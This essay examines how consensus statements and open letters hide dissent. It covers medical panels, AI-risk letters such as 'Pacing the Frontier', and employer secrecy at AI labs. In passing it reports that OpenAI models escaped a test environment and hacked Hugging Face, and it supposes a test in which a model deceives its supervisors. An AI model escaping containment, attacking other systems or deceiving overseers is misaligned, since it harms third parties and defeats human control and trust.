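Shrier argues in *Consensus statements that fail to recognise dissent are flawed by design* (*British Journal of Sports Medicine*) that the usual consensus procedure can suppress valid opinions even when nobody intends it. An earlier version of the review, *Consensus meetings and statements are flawed by design* (2020), describes how this happens. Organisers may avoid inviting known opponents because they make meetings harder. Most medical panels don't define in advance how much agreement counts as consensus, and one International Olympic Committee statement required only a simple majority. Small groups write the text after the meeting, and nobody takes a formal vote on the wording.

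Shrier reports that organisers often tell authors that approving the text does not mean agreeing with it. This instruction asks authors for joint acceptance of the text. It is a sensible way to finish a document, but readers who see a list of authors don't know about the instruction.

His main proposal is to copy supreme courts by having participants sign either a majority opinion or one of several minority opinions, and printing them all in the statement. He also wants panels to show how many members disagreed with each part, since readers might trust a recommendation that passed 8–1 more than one that passed 5–4. When colleagues feared that this would confuse readers, he answered that it is better to be "appropriately confused rather than inappropriately certain". He adds that panels that recommend research methods should review the literature on methods as well as the medical studies.

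Shrier illustrates the proposal by writing minority opinions for past statements. In 2005, an expert group divided concussions into "simple" ones, which clear up within ten days, and "complex" ones, which last longer or involve more than a minute's unconsciousness. Shrier's imagined minority objects that a doctor treating an injured player generally cannot know how long the symptoms will last. The group unanimously dropped the distinction at its 2008 meeting.

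The example shows what a minority opinion could have contributed, but Shrier wrote it fifteen years later, knowing the outcome. He does not show that any member held this view in 2005. If none did, a different voting procedure would have changed nothing, and the panel would have needed different members. Shrier accepts that the model still requires the right mix of people and that nobody has evaluated it.

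### A dissent over blood pressure

A minority opinion followed the 2014 American blood-pressure guideline, known as JNC 8 after the Eighth Joint National Committee. Doctors had aimed to bring most patients' systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) below 140 millimetres of mercury. The panel raised the target to below 150 for people aged 60 or over without diabetes or kidney disease.

By the usual count, five of the panel's 17 members disagreed. In January 2014, within a month of the guideline's release, Jackson Wright and four colleagues published "the minority view" in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They wanted to keep the target at 140 for most patients under 80, and warned that a looser target could reverse a long decline in strokes and heart disease. Wright was also an author of the guideline, though he opposed its best-known recommendation. The guideline acknowledged that some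 members preferred 140, but it did not give their number or set out their case in full.

Both sides had read the same trials, which showed that treating older people with high readings prevents strokes. The few trials that compared a target below 140 with a higher one were too small to show which was better. The majority would not recommend the lower target without trials that showed a benefit. The minority thought that anyone who wanted to relax an established target should have to show that this was safe. The dispute was therefore partly about who had the burden of proof, which expertise in blood pressure does not decide.

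Later trials favoured the minority. In 2015 an American trial, SPRINT, compared a target below 120 with one below 140 in 9,361 people aged 50 or over at raised risk of heart disease. The lower target cut major cardiovascular events by a quarter and deaths by slightly more, though it also caused more fainting and kidney injury. Wright helped run the trial, and so did Suzanne Oparil, who had co-chaired the JNC 8 panel. In 2021 a Chinese trial, STEP, assigned 8,511 patients aged 60 to 80 to a target of either 110 to 129 or 130 to 149. Cardiovascular events occurred in 3.5 per cent of the lower-target group and 4.6 per cent of the higher-target group.

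Neither trial directly compared 140 with 150. Even the patients with the higher target in STEP averaged about 135 after a year. But if going well below 140 helps older patients, they probably lose something by staying just under 150. American cardiologists adopted a target below 130 in 2017. American family doctors kept 150 that year and moved to 140 in 2022.

The JNC 8 case shows why the arithmetic of the dam shouldn't be taken literally. If twelve independent experts disagreed with five, and each was right 80 per cent of the time, the odds would be 4⁷, or about 16,000 to 1, in favour of the majority. But the JNC 8 members were not independent, because they relied on the same few trials, and nobody had reason to assume that each was right 80 per cent of the time on a question those trials had left open. A doctor in 2014 could learn more from the minority's reasons than from its size.

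### The case for minority reports

Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, argues that scientific groups should publish a minority report beside the majority's whenever they cannot reach consensus, because a joint text tends to include only what everyone can accept. Her example is the IPCC's 2007 report, whose authors could not agree how much melting ice sheets would add to sea-level rise and left that contribution out of the projections. Later observations were well above the projected rise. The report disclosed the omission, but someone who read only the headline numbers would have underestimated the danger.

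Dang also expects minority reports to improve the majority's work. She quotes US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who found that an impressive dissent made the justice writing for the majority refine and clarify the opinion. Minority reports could also let scientists who disagree with a result stay on the project and get credit for their work, whereas now they may have to take their names off the paper.

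Critics fear that minority reports would give fringe views undeserved standing. A crank on a panel of twenty could publish under the panel's name, and reporters might treat the minority report as equal to the majority's. Dang replies that a group whose members respond to reasons and care about the truth is unlikely to produce fringe reports, and that discussion within the group will separate serious objections from the rest. This works only if the members are well chosen. A chair with strict admission standards can exclude honest dissenters along with the cranks, which brings back the problem of stacking.

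Dang worries more about special interests. A company that wants to delay regulation needs only one friendly member to get a minority report. She would require signatures on both reports, and concedes that the model may not suit groups that special interests have already captured. Signatures help readers look for conflicts of interest, but they also identify a junior dissenter to the colleagues she contradicts. Printing the number of signatories beside each report would address false equality more directly, because readers would see when the split was one against nineteen.

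Even a fairly presented minority view may weaken public support for a policy. Dang cites a 2014 study by Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen in which modest amounts of scientific dissent reduced support for environmental policy. If people generally react that way, they do the opposite of what Dellsén recommends. Dellsén also suggests that scientists who address the public should report how opinion in their field is distributed instead of giving their own views. That advice would be compatible with a minority report that includes a head count, but not with a lone dissenter on television.

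Few groups have so far used the option to write a minority report. A US National Institutes of Health programme convened panels on contentious medical questions from 1977 to 2013 and allowed minority reports. It produced more than 160 consensus reports and only three minority reports. Dang uses these figures to answer the worry that dissents would multiply. The figures may also mean that members with doubts found it too awkward to write a minority report. If so, the absence of one is weak evidence that a panel agreed.

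*What we mean when we say semantic*, a glossary for researchers who study meaning and memory, made dissent much easier. Any author who could not accept a definition could write an objection, as often as they liked and anonymously if they preferred, and the glossary printed each one unedited with the definition's background notes. Every dissenter chose to be named, but disagreeing about the meaning of words carries less risk than contradicting an employer or a government. The glossary also printed the average endorsement and confidence for each definition, so readers could see when support was lukewarm even if no one had written a dissent.

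## What a signature on an AI open letter shows

The glossary let its authors object to any definition and record their confidence in it. Someone asked to support an open letter can usually only sign or decline, so people with very different opinions can sign the same letter.

A researcher who signs a letter that warns of an AI catastrophe and asks for a licensing agency may believe all of it. She may also find the warning overblown but want the agency, or think the agency would be useless but want newspapers to write about the danger. She could be bargaining, like a worker who votes for a strike in the hope that the vote alone will win a pay rise. Or she may believe none of the letter and sign because a friend organised it, because her employer needs her support, or because she worries that colleagues will notice if her name is missing.

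### Why people signed the "Pause" letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Before publishing the letter, FLI had personally asked hundreds of researchers and people in industry to sign it. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec asked some of these early signers why they had signed.

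Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for a course as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it was not peer reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly every early signer with ties to MIT. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails (a 26 per cent response rate) and interviewed 21 signers. The interviewees read and approved what the study reported about them.

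Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause, and several thought a pause was the wrong step. Few said they had signed because they agreed with all or even most of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signer had not read the whole text. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in Johannesburg, was closer to the typical view. He said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

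All of them were uneasy about the speed of AI development, and most had a particular audience in mind. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist in Vancouver, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, wanted to prod regulators, because he thought they could make a difference and a thousand signatures could not. Baeza-Yates saw that the famous signatories would attract public attention. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models more reliable, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

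The signers' own opinions were sometimes milder than the text and sometimes stronger. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that FLI warned of. "Doomsday is not upon us," said Vardi, who worried more about online fraud, political division and lost jobs. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, so a six-month pause was much less than he wanted.

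Vardi and others adopted a text they did not believe as a way to start a debate, which is closer to acceptance. It was not preference falsification, since Vardi let the students quote him by name and nobody seems to have pressured him to sign. Anyone who counted these signatures as votes for a pause would still have been mistaken.

The study cannot show how common such reservations were. Three-quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed did not contribute, and signers who disliked parts of the letter may have been more eager to explain themselves. Most interviews took place a month or more after publication. By then the letter had attracted heavy criticism, which may have made some signers play down their support. The finding about agreement also concerns why people signed, and someone who signs a letter for the publicity can still agree with most of it. By Struckman and Kupiec's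 count, more than 50,000 people had signed within two months. Most had received no personal request from FLI, so they may have agreed with the letter more than the first hundred signers did.

The letter also made opinion look more neatly divided than it was. In July 2023 BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, circulated its own letter. Fortune (2023) reported that the BCS signers strongly disagreed with predictions of doom, and BCS had already called the proposed pause unrealistic. Many of the Pause signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed also doubted both the predictions and the pause, even though the two lists of signers suggested opposed camps.

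### Fewer words, more names

Each claim in a letter gives somebody a reason not to sign it. Suppose a letter makes ten claims and each researcher has an 80 per cent chance of accepting each one, independently of the others. About 11 per cent of researchers (0.8¹⁰) will accept all ten, whereas 80 per cent would accept a letter with a single claim. Organisers who want many sincere signatures therefore have a reason to include fewer claims.

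On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they had kept the statement short to make this easier.

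A signature on this sentence is better evidence of belief than a signature on the Pause letter, because nobody could overlook the word "extinction" and the sentence contains little else that a signer might have disagreed with but accepted. But it leaves open how likely extinction is, how soon it might come, whether it would result from misuse or from systems that nobody can control, and what anyone should do about it. A researcher who puts the chance at one in two can sign, and so can one who puts it at one in a thousand, because even that chance of losing everyone would deserve attention. One signer may want a worldwide ban, while another thinks her own lab should build the most powerful systems first because it is more careful than its rivals. After signing, the three chief executives went on training larger models, which the sentence did not rule out.

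Vague wording in a letter can hide how much its signatories disagree. Suppose that of 100 researchers, 20 put the chance of a catastrophe below 1 per cent, 40 between 1 and 10 per cent, 30 between 10 and 50 per cent, and 10 above 50 per cent. If they all sign any letter they agree with, one with the wording "a chance of at least 10 per cent" gets 40 signatures, and one with "at least 1 per cent" gets 80. If the wording is "a real risk", with no number, the same 80 people may sign, but a minister who takes "real" to mean at least 10 per cent will be wrong about half of them.

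Vague wording can also lose signatures, because someone who wants a ban may refuse to sign a text she finds too weak. Organisers seem to worry less about this than about being too specific, probably because a long list of names attracts more attention than a precise demand.

### The OpenAI staff letter

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. By Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter to the directors. The Guardian credited Wired and the journalist Kara Swisher with first reporting the letter, and Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced the text that Wired had posted.

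The staff wrote that the board had shown it "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and had never given written evidence for its allegations. They demanded that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman and appoint two new independent directors, and that all its current members resign. Otherwise the signers "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary run by Altman and Brockman, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. They wrote that they would take this step "imminently", which made the threat sound firm, but the words "may choose" left each signer free to stay.

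The list grew within hours. Neowin reported nearly 500 names, and Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 out of roughly 770 employees. The Decoder (2023) first reported about 650 and then 730. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees, or 97 per cent, had signed by the end of Monday. Altman returned within days, so it is not known how many would have left.

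The signers had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital and possibly others had offered to buy OpenAI employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The buyers had not yet paid, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

Business Insider later interviewed current and former OpenAI employees, and two other outlets reported on the interviews. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* reports that some employees had felt pressured to sign. One current employee claimed that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft and called it the slowest of the big companies. Base salaries at OpenAI typically started at $300,000, with shares worth about $2 million over four years. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match employees' pay, and one employee doubted that the company would make up for the lost shares. DailyAI's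 *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes a former employee who called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Another employee said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake".

These remarks come from a handful of anonymous people, some of whom had already left the company, and it is easy to call a threat a bluff after it has worked. The remarks also concern different parts of the letter, and the talk of a bluff is about the threat to leave. Someone who never intended to join Microsoft could still sincerely want Altman back, and so could someone who thought him a mediocre chief executive but expected her shares to collapse in value without him. Neither remark shows what the speaker thought of the board's competence. The reports of pressure matter more because they suggest that some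 people signed a demand they did not support, but they do not establish how many did so or who pressured them.

Even without explicit pressure, a doubter would have found it hard to refuse. In the example of ten researchers with the same doubt, each person who spoke made it easier for the next to speak, but at OpenAI each new signature made it harder to stay off the list. When 500 people had signed, someone who had not was one of about 270. By Monday night she was one of 23, some of whom may have been ill or on holiday, and if Altman returned he could easily work out who they were. Her own signature would hardly have changed the outcome by then, so she would have gained nothing by refusing except the satisfaction of being honest.

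Ilya Sutskever's signature is the hardest to read as a plain statement of belief. As OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, he had voted to dismiss Altman on the Friday. On the Monday he signed a letter that called the board incompetent, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in its actions. He may have changed his mind after seeing the effects of the dismissal. But he also promised to do everything he could "to reunite the company", and he could have signed for that purpose without changing his opinion of Altman.

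### A request that many people could sign

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that AI would then advance too fast for people to understand or control it, and said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

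In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz admired the letter's drafting and explained why so many people signed it. The organisers distinguished preparing to intervene from intervening, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and did not spell out the threat to human survival. People could therefore sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down. Mowshowitz would have gone further, but judged that the organisers had included about as much content as they could while still getting the signatures they wanted.

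Some readers attributed to the letter a request that its drafters had left out. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that the signers had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development. That request is much stronger than the one in the letter, and some of the signers would have refused to sign it.

Some signers expressed reservations in their comments. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, contains 1,134 signers and 70 comments from the day of publication. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google expected pacing to be extremely difficult to attempt and thought it could do more harm than good without proper care, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form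 the tools should take, and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive". Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what the "ability to deliberately pace" AI development meant.

Other signers wanted far more than the statement requested. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought that countries might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's pursuit of machines smarter than people "insane and suicidal". Luke Bennett, also of Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", which is nearly the opposite of Sawyer's view.

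This was open disagreement, not private dissent. The organisers printed the comments on the same page as the statement, which made them more open about disagreement than many medical panels are. But only about 6 per cent of the signers commented, and people with strong feelings or unusual reservations were probably more likely to do so. Nobody knows whether the other 94 per cent were closer to Hadfield's view or Carroll's.

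### What the signers hoped to make known

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement had also used the phrase "common knowledge" to describe their aim.

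A signed open letter makes sense as a remedy for pluralistic ignorance. Most researchers at two rival labs might think the industry may need to slow down one day, yet propose no plan because each expects the others to dismiss it. They could learn from an anonymous poll how many agree. With a public list of names, they would also know that their rivals have seen it, which matters when each lab will slow down only if it expects the other to follow.

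However, a list of signatures can create common knowledge only of the text that everyone signed. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped that people in China, America and the various labs would come to see "that all the rest of us also think we need to slow this down". But the signers had agreed only that the world might need the ability to slow down, and Hadfield signed although he saw no present danger. If governments acted on Klingner's reading and began to negotiate an immediate slowdown, they might find much less support than the list suggested.

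Some signers later took stronger positions. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Jacob Coxon, another signer, resigned from Anthropic that month with a warning about human extinction. Neither man's statement shows that he was holding something back in July. Their views could have changed in the weeks between, when OpenAI learned more about the Hugging Face attack. A person can also sign a modest request because he thinks it more likely to succeed than the one he would have written.

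Critics suspected the signers of exaggerating their concern. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, as saying that the companies "could just stop". Others thought that established firms wanted rules that would keep out competitors. Sinofsky's objection is weak evidence about the signers' beliefs, because the statement explained why a company might want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. The suspicion about competitors is harder to dismiss, at least for signers who were executives or shareholders. If it were correct, some of them would privately think the danger smaller than the statement implied. But a commercial interest in a claim does not show that a person disbelieves it, and most of the signers were not executives.

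The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. A signer could share his doubt about whether pacing would work and still want someone to look for an answer. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, signed while naming an arms race with China as the largest threat.

### What employers wanted

The companies' different reactions gave their employees different reasons to sign or to hesitate. Anthropic supported the statement, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it along with several of his co-founders. OpenAI also endorsed it and said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development. Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI "safely and securely to benefit society", Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Meta declined to comment, Gold reported. On the day Meta's chief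 scientist for AI signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his rivals' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

Someone at Anthropic who signed was therefore agreeing with her boss, and a cynic might say she signed out of loyalty. The pressure was probably mild, because about nine in ten of her colleagues had not signed by the end of the first day, whereas at OpenAI in 2023 nearly everyone had. A signer at Meta took a position that her chief executive seemed to dislike, so her signature is stronger evidence of what she believes. The same reasoning applies in the dam example, where ten engineers who all contradict the owner cannot be giving in to him.

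The organisers also let people sign anonymously, and 267 of the 1,134 signers in akrolsmir's copy, nearly a quarter, did so. They could not have been trying to impress an employer or avoid having their absence noticed, so their signatures are probably among the most sincere. But they apparently saw some reason to keep their names off a statement that two of the largest employers had endorsed.

### Why neither 97 nor 4 per cent measures opinion

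Newspapers and bloggers gave several totals for *Pacing the Frontier*, all correct when they appeared. The list had 1,134 names on 28 July. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Mowshowitz counted 1,224. On 2 August the programmer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324, which was 17 per cent more than on the first day. The list grew because more people had heard of the letter, so the increase does not show that support for its request rose by a sixth in five days.

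On the evening of 28 July the researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the size of each company's workforce. Mowshowitz relayed his tally.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The figures are rough. Trask took the headcounts from LinkedIn, where people describe their own jobs. Some people leave a company without updating their profiles, and others have no profile. He counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which can count a person twice if the company's name also appears in their job title or comment. The akrolsmir copy lists slightly fewer signers for each company (533, 330 and 191), although some of the difference may come from people who signed later that day.

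The figure for Google has a bigger problem because the signers included employees outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, but 10,219 can only be the headcount of DeepMind or something of similar size. Google's parent company employs well over 150,000 people, so 199 signatures come to about 0.1 per cent of its staff. If 10,219 is the right headcount for DeepMind, the share of DeepMind staff who signed must be below 1.9 per cent, because some of the 199 worked elsewhere in Google.

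Even with perfect headcounts, the tally would not measure opinion. If all 1,095 signers agreed with the request, support could be anywhere from 4.2 per cent, if none of the other 25,164 employees agreed, to 100 per cent, if all of them did. An employee may not have signed because she opposed the request, thought it too weak, distrusted the US government, disliked petitions or never saw the statement. She may also have feared for her job or her shares, a worry that current and former lab staff had raised in "A Right to Warn", a 2024 open letter. Mowshowitz adds that the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known people signed.

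The 97 per cent at OpenAI has the opposite weakness, because some people may have signed without agreeing. One equation covers both letters. Let s be the share of employees who agree with a letter's request, r the share of those people who sign, and q the share of the others who sign anyway. Then

share who sign = r × s + q × (1 − s).

An outsider can see only the left side, and the three quantities on the right are unknown. The table shows how s changes when r or q changes. In the rows for the 2023 letter, everyone who agrees signs, so r is 1. In the rows for *Pacing the Frontier*, nobody signs without agreeing, so q is 0.

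| Letter | Assumption | Share of staff who agree |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter (97% signed) | None of those who disagree sign | 97% |
| | Half of those who disagree sign | 94% |
| | 90% of those who disagree sign | 70% |
| | 95% of those who disagree sign | 40% |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (4.2% signed) | Everyone who agrees signs | 4% |
| | Half of those who agree sign | 8% |
| | One in ten of those who agree signs | 42% |
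| | One in twenty of those who agree signs | 83% |

Moderate pressure to sign would have changed the 2023 figure surprisingly little. Even if half the doubters had given in, 94 per cent of the staff would have sincerely wanted Altman back. The doubters could have been a large group only if nearly all of them signed, which is possible when not signing is so conspicuous and the threat is so easy to make. The figure for *Pacing the Frontier* depends much more on the assumed signing rate, and one in ten is not implausibly low for a petition that many employees had only just heard of.

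Signatures give a lower limit on how many people support a request, provided the signers mean what they sign. At least several hundred people at frontier labs wanted their government to prepare for a slowdown and were willing to sign their names to that, which is worth knowing whatever their colleagues thought. Even this lower limit can be too high, because people like Vardi may sign a letter while rejecting its request. The limit looks more reliable for *Pacing the Frontier*, since the request was modest and even the most hesitant commenters supported it in some form.

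Narrowing the range would require surveying people who did not sign. If 60 per cent of a random sample of 200 non-signers at Anthropic agreed with the request, support across the company would be about 64 per cent (9.8 per cent who signed, plus 60 per cent of the other 90.2), give or take six points for sampling error. That estimate would be sound only if the 200 employees answered and felt free to be honest.

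## Silence owed to an employer: contracts, shares and dismissal

Employees can tell their managers what they think and still go unheard outside the company. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttles, advised against launching *Challenger* the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rings too stiff to hold back hot gas. The forecast for that night was well below freezing. On the coldest earlier flight, gas had leaked past some of the seals at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C). In a telephone conference with NASA, Thiokol recommended waiting until the seals were at least that warm.

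Officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, challenged the reasoning. One said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's staff in Utah asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend a launch, without asking the engineers to vote, and one of them read the recommendation to NASA. An official asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody answered. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

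The presidential commission on the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation, or that its engineers still opposed the launch. Boisjoly told the commission that he "was never asked nor polled". He also said that he had made his case and that managers were entitled to decide, so he may have stayed silent at the end of the call more out of respect for their authority than out of fear. After he and a colleague, Allan McDonald, testified, Thiokol gave both men lesser duties, but it reinstated McDonald when members of Congress objected.

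In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the managers followed their usual rules and that the engineers' case looked weak that night, partly because a seal had also leaked on a much warmer flight. Even if the managers' judgement was reasonable, the people above them needed to know that the specialists disagreed.

### Secrets and opinions

Colleagues can discourage dissent informally, but an employer can also require silence by contract, pay for it, or dismiss people who break it. Some of this is legitimate, because a lab has good reason to keep its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), customers' data and unrepaired security flaws secret. Protecting these secrets does not require an employee to hide her opinions. A rule suppresses opinion when it stops her from calling the company careless even if she reveals nothing confidential.

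In practice, opinions and secrets overlap, because the reasons for an opinion may be secret. If an unreleased test shows a model deceiving the people who supervise it, an employee who has seen the result can say that she is more worried than she was last month, but not why. Outsiders may reasonably ignore a worry without evidence. Secrecy also restrains an employee who thinks the danger is exaggerated because she has watched the next model fail at simple tasks.

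### Shares in return for silence

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance team and resigned in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to build advanced AI responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Kokotajlo refused with nearly $2 million at stake.

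Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares and bore his signature. The signature does not prove that he knew, since executives sign many documents they have not read closely. Within days OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and released former staff from it, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. Kokotajlo kept his shares.

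While the agreements were secret, outsiders could not tell who had signed one, so a former employee's silence before May 2024 is very weak evidence of what she thought. The release removed some of the pressure and so provided a rough test of the kind suggested by Kuran's definition of a private preference. Some former staff spoke out within weeks, but most said nothing. Many may have had no complaint. Others still owed OpenAI confidentiality and could sell their shares only in sales the company arranged.

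Anthropic had also used such clauses in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024. He said the company had never tied the clauses to vested equity, would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns, and now considered their routine use a mistake.

### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements covering risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support "a culture of open criticism". Their boldest request, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), was that companies not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have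 failed". A company could fairly object that this would let each employee decide when the other processes had failed.

Six of the thirteen signers withheld their names. Eleven signers came from OpenAI. All four who still worked there signed anonymously, while five of the seven who had left gave their names. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only named signer still employed at either company. Thirteen people are too few to show how common fear was at either company, but the pattern is what one would expect if current staff had more to lose than former staff.

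According to Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record*, OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that "rigorous debate is crucial" and that its staff were free to criticise it. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline. The four anonymous signatures suggest that some employees did not trust these assurances, though the signatories may also have withheld their names for reasons unrelated to their employer.

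Other critics wanted the signers to say more. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that they gave few details of the company's recklessness, and CASMI's *The Open Letter*, from a research centre at Northwestern University, called the focus on contracts disappointing because the public needed to hear about the dangers. The complaint is only partly fair, since people who say that confidentiality prevents them from explaining a risk can hardly explain it in the same letter. However, the signers could have argued from public evidence, and they said little about how dangerous they thought AI was beyond listing risks that ranged from inequality to human extinction.

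### Who may speak and what staff may publish

Large companies commonly require staff to clear interviews with a press office. This is reasonable when an employee speaks for the company, but it also affects what the public hears. When a journalist asks a lab for someone to discuss catastrophic risk, the lab chooses who speaks. That person may be sincere, but colleagues who disagree may never be heard. It is not publicly known how often labs refuse permission because of an employee's opinions. Some OpenAI staff have criticised the company on social media without permission for each post, so the approval of interviews did not silence them altogether.

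There is more evidence of control over research papers. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. He blamed the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI and left in October 2024, thought some limits on publication were reasonable. He had helped to shape OpenAI's limits but had come to find them too restrictive for his work.

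In December 2025 Wired reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left as the company grew more reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. One of them, Tom Cunningham, reportedly told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but also had to build solutions, because it was putting the technology into the world. A spokesman said the team's work was rigorous and OpenAI had widened the scope of that work.

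Wired relied largely on unnamed sources, and a manager may reject a paper because it is poor. Still, the two accounts could both be true. If a company publishes bad news only when it can also announce a remedy, it will publish less bad news, even if nobody asks a researcher to change a result. The economists' findings concerned jobs, so the episode is little evidence about extinction or loss of control.

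Commercial control can also hide findings that might reassure the public, such as evidence that a model is weaker than people think. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months, and had held back one that compared its Gemini model unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

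### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. None of them had been a private dissenter, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* collects what they posted while they worked there. Balesni thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely "to kill all humans". Korbak was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he could say so. These posts are good evidence that OpenAI tolerated blunt public criticism for some time.

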